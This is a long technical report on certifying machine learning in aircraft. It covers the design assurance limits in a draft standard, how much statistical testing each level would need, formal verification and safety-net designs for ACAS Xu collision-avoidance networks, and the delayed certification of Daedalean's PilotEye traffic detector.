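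Excluding components that keep learning in service is closer to a judgement of principle. The committee's slides describe this as a way to limit risk, and the plans for the second issue do not mention lifting the exclusion. The FAA has a similar view, and Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes its warning that a system still learning "may adapt in a manner that degrades performance". But the FAA wants separate assurance methods for such systems, which falls short of a permanent ban.

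The DAL C limit is harder to classify. The committee justifies it as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. Bezzecchi and colleagues say it exists because the members, who include the authorities, have not agreed on any guidance for DAL A or B. EASA has set the same limit. It will at first accept only applications whose learned constituents contain no DAL A or B items, and it expects to reconsider as assurance techniques improve. The limit is therefore provisional, but nobody has set a date for raising it. The committee has promised that the second issue will cover more techniques, but it has made no such promise about higher levels.

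### How much testing each level would need

The rule that *n* trials without a failure support a rate of about 3/*n*, known as the "rule of three", shows why DAL C is a natural place to stop. It assumes that a component fails at a constant rate of *p* per flight hour, independently from one hour to the next, so its chance of running for *n* hours without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a rate as high as *p* with 95% confidence, testers need this chance to be 5% or less, which gives

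n ≥ ln(20) / p ≈ 3 / p.

The table applies this to the usual targets, with an imaginary fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

| Failure condition | Usual DAL | Target per hour | Hours without a failure | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | C | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 1 year |
| Hazardous | B | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 100 years |
| Catastrophic | A | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 10,000 years |

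A determined company could collect 300,000 hours, perhaps by running the component on airliners in service without connecting it to anything, but the aircraft would be obsolete before any company could collect 30 million hours.

Even the smallest figure is optimistic, because it holds only if the test flights resemble later service and someone notices every failure. If the component fails once during the test, the required test time rises from 300,000 hours to about 474,000. Retraining the model produces a different component, so strictly speaking the count starts again.

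But the calculation alone does not determine a DAL. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025), from NASA's Ames Research Center, explains that the guidelines for software deliberately avoid failure probabilities. A DAL and a probability target are associated only because engineers derive both from the severity of the failure. No one has tested Level A software for three billion hours, and no software would have been approved at Level A if approval required it.

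Authorities accept conventional software at Level A because reviewers can trace each requirement down to the code. They can't do this with a network, so measured performance has to make up for part of the missing argument. Going by the table, it might do so at DAL C but could not at DAL B. This is a reason for the limit, though not the one the committee gives, and it would be much weaker if researchers found another way to examine trained parameters.

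### From missed images to a safety target

Test scores for a network are usually error rates per image, while safety targets apply to whole flights. Pai shows how to get from one to the other. The method treats a model's errors as random because the inputs are random, even though a frozen network always gives the same output for the same input. A model's failure probability is the share of situations, weighted by how often they occur, in which it gives the wrong answer.

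The example is a system that warns pilots when they are taxiing towards a "No Entry" sign. A camera takes twelve images as the aircraft approaches, a network checks each one for the sign, and the system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six. The pilots are also watching for signs, so a missed warning counts as a minor failure. Pai divides the allowed failure rate among the parts of the system and arrives at a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for the learned component, or two missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations.

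The system misses a sign when the network fails on seven or more of the twelve images. If it fails on each image with probability *m*, independently of the rest, then

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) · mⁱ · (1 − m)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of twelve. This stays within the limit as long as *m* is no more than about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, for which the formula gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵. A network that overlooks the sign in one image out of ten is therefore good enough for this job. To check that its true error rate is close enough to the measured one, Pai calculates that a team would need at least 26,393 independent images.

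The result depends heavily on the assumption, which Pai defends, that misses are independent. Pai's arithmetic can be extended to a target a million times stricter, 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, as if a missed sign were catastrophic. If misses are independent, the permitted miss rate per image falls only from 12.4% to about 1.6%, which plenty of networks could manage. But the twelve images show the same sign, in the same light, within a few seconds, so a single cause could make the network miss the sign in all of them. If unusual glare did this for one sign in every 100,000, the resulting miss rate of 10⁻⁵ would be a twentieth of the original target but 50,000 times the stricter one, however well the network did on ordinary images.

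To rule out a shared cause that rare, testers would need about 300,000 approaches to signs without seeing it, and billions to meet the tighter target. The arithmetic can therefore support a modest safety claim fairly well, but a claim about severe failures depends almost entirely on rare conditions that no practical test would find.

### The FAA's roadmap and its view of the draft

The FAA took up AI safety later than EASA. *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Pham, 2024) traces the agency's plan to an advisory committee that recommended work on AI assurance in 2022. In response, the FAA published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024, which contains principles and next steps but no detailed requirements. The agency intends to use existing safety rules unless they prove inadequate, start with lower-risk uses, and adopt suitable industry standards.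 It also wants people to treat AI as a tool for which its designer is responsible. *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (Weitering, 2024) points out that the roadmap contains no forecast of when any of this will happen, while EASA expected at the time that fully autonomous airliners would arrive around 2050.

In practice the FAA learns from individual projects. A company and the FAA agree on the evidence for a novel feature in a document called an issue paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how Collins Aerospace used a small neural network in place of a slow conventional algorithm to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins chose a function at DAL D, where the pilot makes the decision, so that both parties could concentrate on what evidence a network needs. They agreed on a method and the FAA approved the issue paper. One of the paper's three authors works for Collins,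 which has an interest in presenting the project as a success, but the choice of such an undemanding function shows that even a willing company and regulator began cautiously.

Unmanned Airspace reported that the FAA planned to involve itself directly in AI projects because they are novel. The agency usually leaves much of the oversight to manufacturers' engineers, so direct involvement takes more of its own staff's time. The FAA also acknowledges in its AI roadmap that uncertainty about acceptable methods is a barrier to bringing products to market.

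The FAA has taken part in drafting the new standard without committing itself to accepting the result. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, its concern is that the draft puts too much emphasis on how developers build a model and too little on evaluating the finished one. It would rather have applicants set requirements for measurable properties of the trained model and then show that the deployed system meets them. These include:

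- how closely its outputs match the expected ones, and how large an error to expect in use;
- how confident the designers can be in those figures;
- how much the output moves when the input changes slightly;
- whether the data cover all valid inputs, and what the model does with inputs outside that range.

EASA worries mostly about timing, because it wants the standard to support the rules it is writing under the AI Act. It also insists that the standard keep covering both aircraft and air traffic systems and draw on a range of real projects.

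If the two authorities end up with different requirements, a manufacturer may have to certify the same network twice. Bezzecchi and colleagues think the extra cost would probably keep machine learning out of aircraft altogether. They may be overstating this because they are arguing for a common standard, but excluding machine learning for this reason would give up capability without improving safety.

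### Too permissive or too strict

The committee describes its approach as performance-based and equates safety in machine learning with meeting thresholds and accepting some error. One can object that this is too permissive, even at DAL C. An average error of 3% of a helicopter's maximum weight is compatible with an occasional error of 30%, which could cause a terrain warning system that relies on the estimate to fail. *ML meets aerospace*, a 2024 review by Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, still lists generalisation, unintended behaviour and the sufficiency of verification among the field's open research questions. A passing score is only as reliable as the test data behind it, and it is unclear how much assurance the score provides if nobody knows when verification is sufficient.

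The committee has a partial answer. Measured performance is not the only safeguard, because developers must also control the data, the training and the conversion to aircraft hardware, and a failure at DAL C should not normally kill anyone. The FAA would put more weight on measurement. Its complaint conflicts with the charge that the draft is too permissive, so a draft that satisfied one critic would probably displease the other.

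Others find the whole approach too strict. Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* quotes an industry figure, Ford, who sees no need to "reinvent assurance" and would verify each feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether or not it contains a neural network. On this view, a network that performs well enough for a DAL B function should be allowed to do it, so a special limit for learned components makes little sense. But behaviour alone is not enough for conventional DAL B software to be approved either. Its developers also provide the chain from requirements to code, and a network's developers cannot provide an equivalent.

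The more practical complaint is that the limit excludes the most valuable functions. Luettig and colleagues plotted the aerospace applications in 70 papers by how critical they were and how complex the method was. They found a cluster of computer vision tasks that were high on both counts. Engineers most need machine learning for these tasks because conventional programs do them badly. Simple, low-risk applications would be the easiest to certify, but Luettig and colleagues caution that their business value has to justify the added cost of certification. Certification might therefore make financial sense only for functions that the limit still excludes.

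Most of the applications researchers have been working on do not seem to need the levels that the draft excludes, so the loss may be smaller than it appears. The same review classed only three of the applications as hazardous, the grade that usually calls for DAL B. The count does not measure the applications' value, however, and one automatic landing system could be worth more than a dozen maintenance tools.

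Postponing the standard affects all learned components, including those with functions well below the limit, because it prolongs the lack of an accepted assurance method. Neogi (2024) argues in a NASA presentation, *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards*, that this lack makes development uneconomically expensive and holds back adoption.

The limit applies to a learned component whatever its test score, so none of these drawbacks is a loss of accuracy. Where the limit excludes a network, aircraft will keep using conventional software or the pilot's eyes. Whether that makes them worse has to be judged by comparing the alternatives for each task.

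Designers may also be able to use a network in a critical function without giving it a critical level. The limit applies to items, and conventional practice sometimes allows an item a lower level than the function it serves if an independent item would prevent the accident. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* cites a 2025 paper in which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby recommend this kind of design for components that engineers can assure only weakly. The independent item could be a strongly assured monitor, like those in conventional avionics, or a different kind of system on standby as a second channel. EASA will not lower a network's level just because it is part of a larger system, so the designer has to show that the protection is independent and that it works. A monitor also has to detect bad outputs without being able to do the network's job, which is much easier when engineers can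 specify what counts as a safe output.

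## Neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance

In aircraft collision avoidance, engineers can specify exactly what a neural network should output. Researchers have built networks for this task by compressing a table that already gives the advice for millions of situations, so engineers can check a network against the table. The problem has also become a popular test for methods of proving properties of neural networks, and there is an unusually full record of how useful such proofs are for certifying aircraft.

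### How ACAS X works out its advice in advance

Airliners carry TCAS II, a system that tracks nearby aircraft and issues instructions to climb or descend when one comes too close. Its logic is a large collection of hand-written rules, and it often raises false alarms. The intended replacement is the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X, or ACAS X. MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a project page from a computing centre in Massachusetts, lists versions Xa for commercial aircraft, Xu for large unmanned aircraft, sXu for small ones and Xr for helicopters. Most neural network research on ACAS X concerns Xu, which can issue instructions to turn.

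The designers of ACAS X do not write a rule for each kind of encounter. They describe encounters in general as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states (where the two aircraft are and how they are moving), the actions available, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward or penalty for each step. A near mid-air collision carries a very large penalty and an alert a small one, so the best policy avoids collisions without bothering the pilot more than it has to. A computer on the ground then works out a score for every action *a* in every state *s*:

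Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′).

Here *r* is the immediate reward, *P* is the probability of being in state *s′* a moment later, and the maximum is over the actions available in *s′*. Each score depends on later ones, so the computer calculates them backwards, a technique called dynamic programming. Engineers do this once and store the results in a table. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, they load the table into the aircraft's avionics, and every second the system estimates the current state and looks up the score of each possible action.

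The program computes the scores from a model that the designers wrote rather than fitting them to examples, so MGHPCC uses the term loosely when it describes this as machine learning. The result is a fixed list that anyone with the standard can check entry by entry.

The table for turns in ACAS Xu has seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. For each combination of inputs, the table holds scores for five advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second. The system needs all five scores, not only the highest, because sensors are never exact. It gives each of several possible states *sᵢ* a weight *bᵢ* and picks the advisory *a* with the largest value of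 Σ bᵢ · Q(sᵢ, a), where Q(sᵢ, a) is the score for that advisory in state *sᵢ*. It can also combine scores across several intruders.

### From gigabytes to megabytes

Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) report in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that dynamic programming produced a table of turn advisory scores hundreds of gigabytes in size. Engineers thinned the table by a factor of 180 by removing points where neighbouring scores were similar, but it still had 120 million grid points and took up over 2 GB. Modern computers can hold that easily, but certifying new computer hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive, so Julian and colleagues wanted something that would run on existing equipment. They estimated that anything under 120 MB would be small enough. Certification was therefore one reason for trying a neural network.

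Simpler compression methods did badly. Decision trees of up to 100 MB chose a different advisory from the table at more than 6% of grid points, while a single 2.4 MB network with six hidden layers and about 600,000 parameters did so at 2.02%. The best and second-best advisories often have nearly equal scores, so a small numerical error can change the advice. Julian and colleagues therefore gave a heavier penalty to errors that lowered the best score or raised one of the others. A network trained this way reproduced 90–94% of the table's turn advisories, compared with 72–74% under ordinary training. Even the higher figure is well below the overall agreement, which seems to be high in large part because there are many states in which the aircraft doesn't need to do anything.

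The large network was also 50 times slower than the table, and the system may have to handle 30 intruders within a second. So the team divided the work among 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Each had six hidden layers of 45 units and about 11,000 parameters. Only one network runs for any given state, so the system was slightly faster than the table and used no more storage than the large network.

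The team then simulated 10 million encounters with sensor noise, using an updated table.

| Version | Near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters | Chance of an alert | Chance of reversing a turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 1.47 | 67.1% | 2.7% |
| First set of 45 networks | 1.85 | 56.7% | 4.8% |
| Final set of 45 networks | 1.45 | 65.1% | 3.1% |

The first set of networks caused 25% more near collisions than the table. Julian and colleagues found a sudden jump in the table's scores, which a continuous function such as a network reproduces poorly. They removed the jump from the training data and applied it afterwards by formula. They also retrained the networks to allow for late adjustments that the working system makes to its scores. In simulated traffic, the final networks were about as safe as the table. If every encounter counts equally, the totals are about 1,451 near collisions against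 1,472, a difference that could easily be chance. The networks also produced somewhat more reversals than the table.

### What a proof about one network covers

Even many simulations leave some cases untested. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) presented a program that can prove that a statement holds for every input within a range, and tested it on the ACAS Xu prototypes.

The networks are made of units that pass on a positive number unchanged (active) or turn a negative one into zero (inactive). For any fixed pattern of active and inactive units, the network is linear and the problem is easy to solve, but a prototype with six layers of 50 units, or 300 in total, has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns. Reluplex treats the network as a system of equations and looks for an input that would violate the property being checked, without going through every pattern separately. If it proves that no such input exists,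 the property holds throughout the range. Katz and colleagues could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier tools could, but the computing time still grows exponentially with network size.

They applied the program to ten properties. One is that the network will command a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. This does not guarantee that the aircraft will avoid the intruder. The network could order a weak left turn, a second later a weak right turn, then left again, and so on. It would satisfy the property every time while the aircraft flew more or less straight into the intruder. The property also permits a turn that comes too late or goes the wrong way.

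The proof covers a single calculation by a single network. But whether two aircraft collide depends on a series of calculations, how the aircraft move between them, and how the system switches networks as the previous advisory changes. Engineers call an analysis of all this closed-loop, and an analysis of the network alone open-loop.

### Proofs about whole encounters

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove closed-loop safety for the full range of speeds and angles. They assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with every advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, all of which favor the system.

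The researchers worked backwards from collisions. They listed every situation in which the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally and have lost vertical separation, and divided these into about 1.27 million groups. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and kept only the positions from which the networks would have given the advisory that leads to the collision. They repeated this second by second. If no positions remain, that group of collisions cannot happen. If the remaining positions go back to a point where the two aircraft were still out of range of each other, the system has failed. They rounded the inputs to a grid before running the networks to make the calculation manageable, then replayed any failure on the original networks without rounding.

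The method found collisions in the original system, usually in less than a minute. In one, a slow aircraft starts turning as soon as a fast intruder comes within range but still doesn't get out of the way. In another, which Bak and Tran found particularly concerning, the aircraft is already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turns it back into that path. In a third, the collision happens shortly after the angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to +180 degrees. Both angles are the same direction, but the network receives them as very different inputs and switches from a weak left turn to a strong right one.

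Some of these would have been hard to find with random testing. When the aircraft were at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced about 17 collisions on average. When the altitude difference was shrinking, the same number of encounters produced an average of 0.07 collisions, or roughly one per 21 million encounters.

Bak and Tran proved that the version with rounded inputs is safe over a narrower range, when the system's own aircraft flies at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. These speeds are faster than an airliner cruises, and Bak and Tran found another collision at 964 feet per second. A manufacturer that insisted on this proof would have to limit the system to speeds that are useless to most drones.

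Other researchers have proved safety for simpler versions. One analysis covered a reduced horizontal system with both speeds fixed and took 227 hours of processor time. Bak and Tran's method took about a minute for the larger prototype networks at the same speeds, again for rounded inputs. Fixing the speeds excludes the combination of a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, which caused most of the collisions.

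These results do not show that compression caused the collisions. Bak and Tran analysed the networks, not the table, and a slow aircraft that starts turning at the edge of the system's range may be unable to avoid a collision whichever one issues the advisories. The table has never been free of collisions either. Its developers judge it by how much it reduces risk over many simulated encounters. *Verification of Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Lookup Tables* holds that networks cannot be certified without exhaustive verification of their safety, a standard that the table itself has not met. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for ACAS X* describes an attempt to formally verify the original design. Because the table is so large, the researchers first identified regions in which an advisory is provably safe, so that they could compare the table with them.

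### A network with part of the table as backup

It is much easier to prove that a network matches the table than that it prevents collisions. This is the basis of a hybrid design by Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*. It works as follows:

1. The engineers take the table as the specification, since the authorities have already recognised it.
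2. They train the networks on the whole table. Overfitting, normally a fault, is welcome here, because there are no unseen cases to prepare for.
3. They divide the space of possible inputs into boxes whose corners are grid points of the table, and note which advisories the table gives at the corners of each box.
4. For every box, verification software checks that the network can give only advisories from that list, wherever in the box the aircraft may be.
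5. They store each box that fails the check, together with the table's entries for it. This is the safety net.
6. In flight, a conventional program checks whether the current state lies in a stored box. If it does, the system uses the table, and otherwise it uses the network.

The match in step 4 allows a little leeway. In 87% of boxes, all corners have the same advisory, and the network must give that advisory. In the other 13%, it may give the advisory of any corner, so the boundary between "turn left" and "turn right" can move by up to the width of a box.

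Damour and colleagues tested the design with both aircraft at the same altitude and at fixed speeds of 438 and 414 feet per second, which they considered the worst case most of the time. That left 304,000 boxes to check. A fast approximate tool handled the easy ones in about 15 minutes, and slower exact solvers, including Reluplex, took 48 to 63 hours on the rest. Letting the speeds vary would raise the number of boxes to nearly 37 billion, about 121,000 times as many. At the same rate, the exact solvers would need more than 600 years, although the work could be split among many computers.

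Accounts differ on how much the fallback has to store. Damour and colleagues report that a list of failed boxes takes about 4 kB with their two preferred network designs, and 974 kB with the design that Katz and colleagues had analysed. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, describing the same study, puts the fallback at between 39 and 162 kB. At 24 bytes per box, the figures for the better networks correspond to between 0.06% and about 2% of the boxes. Whichever is right, the fallback is far smaller than a 4 GB table. Pagetti (2023), one of the team, says that using networks cuts storage from 4 GB to 3 MB.

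The network agreed with the table at about 95% of entries, but agreement is easy at long range. Beyond 10,000 feet, 95% of the table's advisories are "clear of conflict", so a program that never ordered a turn would agree with 95% of them. Below 5,000 feet, only 15% are "clear of conflict", and the network agreed with the table less often at short range.

### The German Aerospace Center's measurements

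Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) published two studies of collision avoidance networks in August 2026. In one, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, they built complete safety nets for two simplified open-source systems, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents. They ran the networks at every grid point and stored the correct advisory wherever a network got it wrong, instead of proving agreement across each box.

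| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points where the network agrees with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Points that need the fallback | 0.35% | 2.23% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the fallback | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Average time per advisory on a desktop processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

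The time is negligible because the system needs only one advisory per second, though an aircraft's processor would be slower than a desktop one. For VCAS, storing the 2.23% of points that the networks get wrong takes 99.4% of the memory. A less accurate network needs a larger fallback, and so more memory, but the system is still correct at every grid point.

The researchers compare these totals with the 4 GiB that the real ACAS Xu table needs, but HCAS and VCAS are far smaller problems. HCAS, for example, fixes both speeds at 200 feet per second. The safety nets also reproduce only the best advisory at each point and discard the scores. A plain list of best advisories, at one byte per grid point, would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, in both cases less than the network and fallback together. The team estimates that a more compact format would reduce VCAS to about 20 MiB. The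 networks save little or no space on these two problems, and the team warns against treating the sizes as estimates for a real system.

A network is more useful where the system needs the scores, as ACAS Xu does to account for uncertain positions and several intruders. Both hybrid designs guarantee only the choice of advisory for one intruder whose position is known, not the scores. A maker would have to show separately that the approximate scores are good enough or find another way to handle uncertainty, and nobody has measured how much either option would reduce safety.

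The DLR guarantee also covers only the grid points. In flight, the system rounds the state to the nearest grid point, whereas ACAS X designs have usually interpolated between scores. Damour and colleagues covered the space between the points, but only for fixed speeds.

Both designs avoid the usual problems with certifying neural networks. A table that lists the correct output for each input is as detailed as any low-level requirement, and engineers can check every entry. They don't need to estimate how well the network generalises, because it never has to generalise. Damour and colleagues drew up a safety case with 120 elements on this basis, and *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (2022) developed the argument for the draft SAE and EUROCAE standard. The draft's DAL C limit would still apply, whatever the engineers had proved about the network.

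Exact agreement with the table does not settle how the system will do in real traffic, so developers still have to test it in simulated encounters that resemble real ones. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, looked for a way to measure the resemblance. They found that the chi-squared test, a standard method that EASA suggests, does not suit data sets as large as theirs. They turned to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the expected share *P(x)* of encounters in each category with the share *Q(x)* in the test data:

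D = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) ).

The measure is zero if the two match and grows as they differ. They propose treating values below 0.05 as excellent and 0.5 or more as a failure, but these limits are their own suggestion. They apply the measure to one parameter at a time and leave combinations to a separate check of completeness. That second check is vital for collision avoidance because a set of tests could include the right shares of slow aircraft and fast intruders but rarely combine them.

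### What the published standard specifies

The operational standard for ACAS Xu is based on lookup tables. EUROCAE's *ED-275 Vol. II* (2020) describes the algorithms for tracking other aircraft and choosing advisories, and RTCA (2020) published the American counterpart, DO-386, in the same month, December 2020. The European volume's introductory text on GlobalSpec, a site that sells standards, refers readers elsewhere for the process of optimising the tables. The idea of replacing the tables with neural networks was already several years old when the standards were published.

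The standard gives makers some freedom in how they build the system. The algorithms are meant to work in various programming languages and on various hardware, as long as the system produces the intended output. GlobalSpec describes some of the algorithms in the American version as prescriptive and others as suggested. DO-385, the sister standard for airliners, allows more freedom. Makers must follow the rules that let aircraft work together, but according to GlobalSpec, they may obtain a waiver from some requirements that merely reflect one way of building the system, if they supply evidence. A maker could perhaps argue for a neural network on similar grounds, and the obvious evidence would be proof that it agrees with the table. But the standards bodies have not written a network into the design, and nothing in these studies suggests that anyone has asked an authority to approve one for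 ACAS Xu and been refused.

### Whether anyone gave up capability

Using the table instead of neural networks has so far sacrificed little, mainly because the networks' chief advantage is that they need less memory. In the best simulations, the networks were about as safe as the table but no safer, as expected of a copy. An aircraft that carries the table gets the same advice, provided its owner can pay for a computer large enough to hold it. The computer also adds weight, and new hardware takes time to certify. If some operators decide that this is too much and fly without ACAS Xu, they lose a safety function, but that loss is due as much to the certification of computers as to caution about neural networks.

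One can argue that forcing the network to agree with the table gives up capability, because it rules out some improvements. Julian and colleagues found individual encounters in which the network avoided a near collision that the table did not, because the network blends smoothly between grid points where the table jumps. But the final networks did not clearly beat the table overall, which weakens the argument. The collisions that Bak and Tran found also show why an authority would hesitate to accept a better average as sufficient, since a system with a good average can still steer an aircraft into a collision that it would otherwise have avoided.

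The earlier change from TCAS II to ACAS X is some evidence against the claim that aviation prefers weaker systems it can understand. Engineers can read the rules in TCAS II, but a table of 600 million scores is too large for anyone to read usefully. Standards bodies still adopted tables of this kind because they expected fewer false alarms and better safety. They could do so because a table is fixed and engineers can look up its entries, even though no one can explain them all.

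The safety net relies on the same features, which are rare among the tasks engineers want machine learning for. ACAS Xu has seven numerical inputs and an agreed answer at every grid point. A network that takes in a small greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, and no table lists which possible images contain a runway.

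## Aircraft projects seeking approval: landing, traffic detection, weight estimation

A company that wants a network to interpret camera images has no table of correct answers to check it against, so it has to persuade the authorities with data, tests and limits on what the system may do. The Swiss company Daedalean has been trying to do this since 2016. Its networks do what pilots do by looking out of the window, such as finding a runway or spotting another aircraft. Its record consists mostly of postponed functions and missed dates. Airbus Helicopters is instead working on a network that estimates how much a helicopter weighs, and its engineers have published measurements of what happened to the network as they prepared it for an aircraft.

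### Daedalean's studies with EASA

Before anyone applied for approval of a product, Daedalean and EASA worked out what evidence an applicant might offer, in a project called Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN). The first study ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and used the example of a camera system that guides an aircraft to a runway. The second ended in May 2021 and used a system that detects other aircraft. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, report the second study and summarise the first. They chose traffic detection because it improves safety, because it is about as complex as the products they expect to see, and because aircraft with more autonomy will need it.

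EASA and Daedalean both supplied authors, so a future applicant helped shape the requirements it would have to meet. The W-shaped process in EASA's guidance came out of the first study. This could have tilted the guidance towards what Daedalean could deliver. But the contract ruled out any expectation of approval, and what happened to Daedalean afterwards doesn't suggest that EASA made approval easy.

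A landing or traffic system processes a stream of images, so one wrong answer need not matter. Cima and colleagues connect the network's errors to failures of the whole system through three elements. Tests on new data put a bound on the network's error rate. A conventional filter or tracker combines the results from successive images, which reduces the effect of an isolated mistake. A monitor checks whether the input resembles the data that the engineers planned for, because the bound means nothing for images of another kind. One way to put these together is

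P(wrong output) ≤ P(wrong, if the input is familiar) + P(input is unfamiliar and the monitor misses it).

The tracker reduces the first term. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a camera takes ten images a second and the network falsely detects an aircraft in one image out of 10,000. The pilot would get 3.6 false alerts an hour. If the tracker waits until an object has appeared in three images in a row, and the errors are independent, the pilot would get about one false alert in 28 million hours. But a smudge on the lens would affect every image, so the errors would not be independent. Pai's calculation for taxiway signs has the same weakness.

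The second term depends on the monitor. A stricter monitor makes the output more trustworthy but also rejects more images that the network would have got right. The pilot can therefore use the system less of the time, although the network is as accurate as before.

Daedalean also froze its networks. Its chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, says in AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye*, an article for private pilots, that the company does all training in its own labs, so the same input always produces the same output in flight.

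### Advice now, control later

Daedalean planned from early on to start with systems that advise the pilot. A roadmap posted on its website lists traffic detection and landing guidance as the first products, both planned for 2023 at DAL C. An upgrade to DAL B in 2024 would let the system control the aircraft directly in an emergency landing. In a brochure, Daedalean (2022) described the eventual goal as fully autonomous flight control, at up to DAL A.

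The authorities' DAL C limit would have kept Daedalean from starting at a higher level. But the company already planned to leave the pilot in charge when using its first product, so it is hard to say whether the authorities or the company chose this restriction.

There is some evidence that Daedalean could already have provided at least partial control. AIN's *Situational Intelligence Empowering Pilots, Enabling Uncrewed Flight* (2025) describes test flights by Daedalean and the avionics company Moog in a Bell OH-58 helicopter. Daedalean's system located the helicopter from features on the ground and passed its position to a flight management system, which could then navigate without satellite signals. The landing function found a suitable site, sent it to the flight management system as a waypoint, and had the helicopter fly a new path to it and land. The article is promotional in tone and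 gives no success rates.

The landing sites in these tests also had a printed marker, similar to a QR code. Gouverneur told Scerri, in an interview for the helicopter magazine Vertical, that the system can also use the "H" painted on most helipads, but that landing away from prepared sites was less mature. Daedalean had therefore demonstrated automatic landing at marked sites but had not yet finished a system for unmarked ones. Only landing at marked sites can count as a capability given up, and a demonstration of it is still some distance from a system that could be trusted without a pilot.

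The first product is PilotEye, a traffic detector for small aeroplanes. It uses a camera to look for gliders, birds, drones and anything else that does not broadcast its position, and alerts the pilot, who decides what to do. AOPA describes it as a backup to existing traffic systems.

PilotEye works less well as visibility gets worse, though it tolerates some dirt, fog and rain on the lens. Any system that uses an ordinary camera would have this limit, whether or not it needed approval. Daedalean is working on adding infrared cameras. AIN claims that the system sees farther and better than a pilot, but offers no figures. Neither article reports that Daedalean gave up a more accurate network to get PilotEye approved. Daedalean did accept a narrower function, a pilot in charge, and a long wait.

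### The first Level 1 certification

PilotEye was supposed to become the first certified system at EASA's Level 1, where AI assists a human. Future Transport News' *Artificial Intelligence for Flight Control and Situational Awareness* reports that the US avionics maker Avidyne, Daedalean's partner on the product since 2020, applied for approval in December 2021. The company applied to the FAA for a supplemental type certificate, which covers modifications to existing aircraft designs, and EASA has been reviewing the project in parallel.

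The expected date then moved repeatedly. AIN's *Avidyne Moving Ahead with AI Avionics* (2022) reported that Avidyne expected certification in 2023. Hughes's *The AI co-pilots set to feature on general aviation aircraft first* (2023) reported that the company was still aiming for that year in May 2023. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* gave early 2025. In October 2024, EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said that EASA's framework would enable a Level 1 certification in 2025, according to Dubois's *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*. In June 2025, AIN expected PilotEye to be ready by the end of the year. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* cites Soudain as saying that EASA might certify an AI traffic detector early in 2026.

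Another candidate besides PilotEye was a system that warns the crew when an aircraft is likely to run off the end of the runway. Dubois reported in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that this system might be approved first, with traffic detection to follow. The FAA's issue paper for the Collins Aerospace cruising-altitude network only settles how to show compliance, so it does not count as a certification.

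No Level 1 certification seems to have happened by September 2026. When AVweb covered EASA's AI conference that month, it mentioned no learned system that EASA had certified for an aircraft. That doesn't prove there is none, but EASA and the manufacturer would both have had good reason to announce one. AVweb did single out a cockpit system that was competing for an award, FOR-DEC AI, which helps a crew organise information and compare options. Its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, stresses that the pilot remains the decision-maker. If PilotEye becomes the first system certified at Level 1, it will be a DAL C system that alerts a pilot. Daedalean is also seeking DAL C for Ailumina Vista, its version for helicopters.

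Some of the delay is because the evidence is of a new kind. The authorities review airborne software in four audits, and by June 2025, three and a half years after the application, Daedalean had passed two of them. AOPA expected the third to start that summer. Gouverneur said that nobody had tried out the new assurance concepts before this project, and that the FAA and EASA were watching each other's progress to stay aligned. But the early dates came from companies with a product to sell, and start-ups often miss their own deadlines. No one has published a breakdown separating the time spent working out new rules from the time the product needed anyway.

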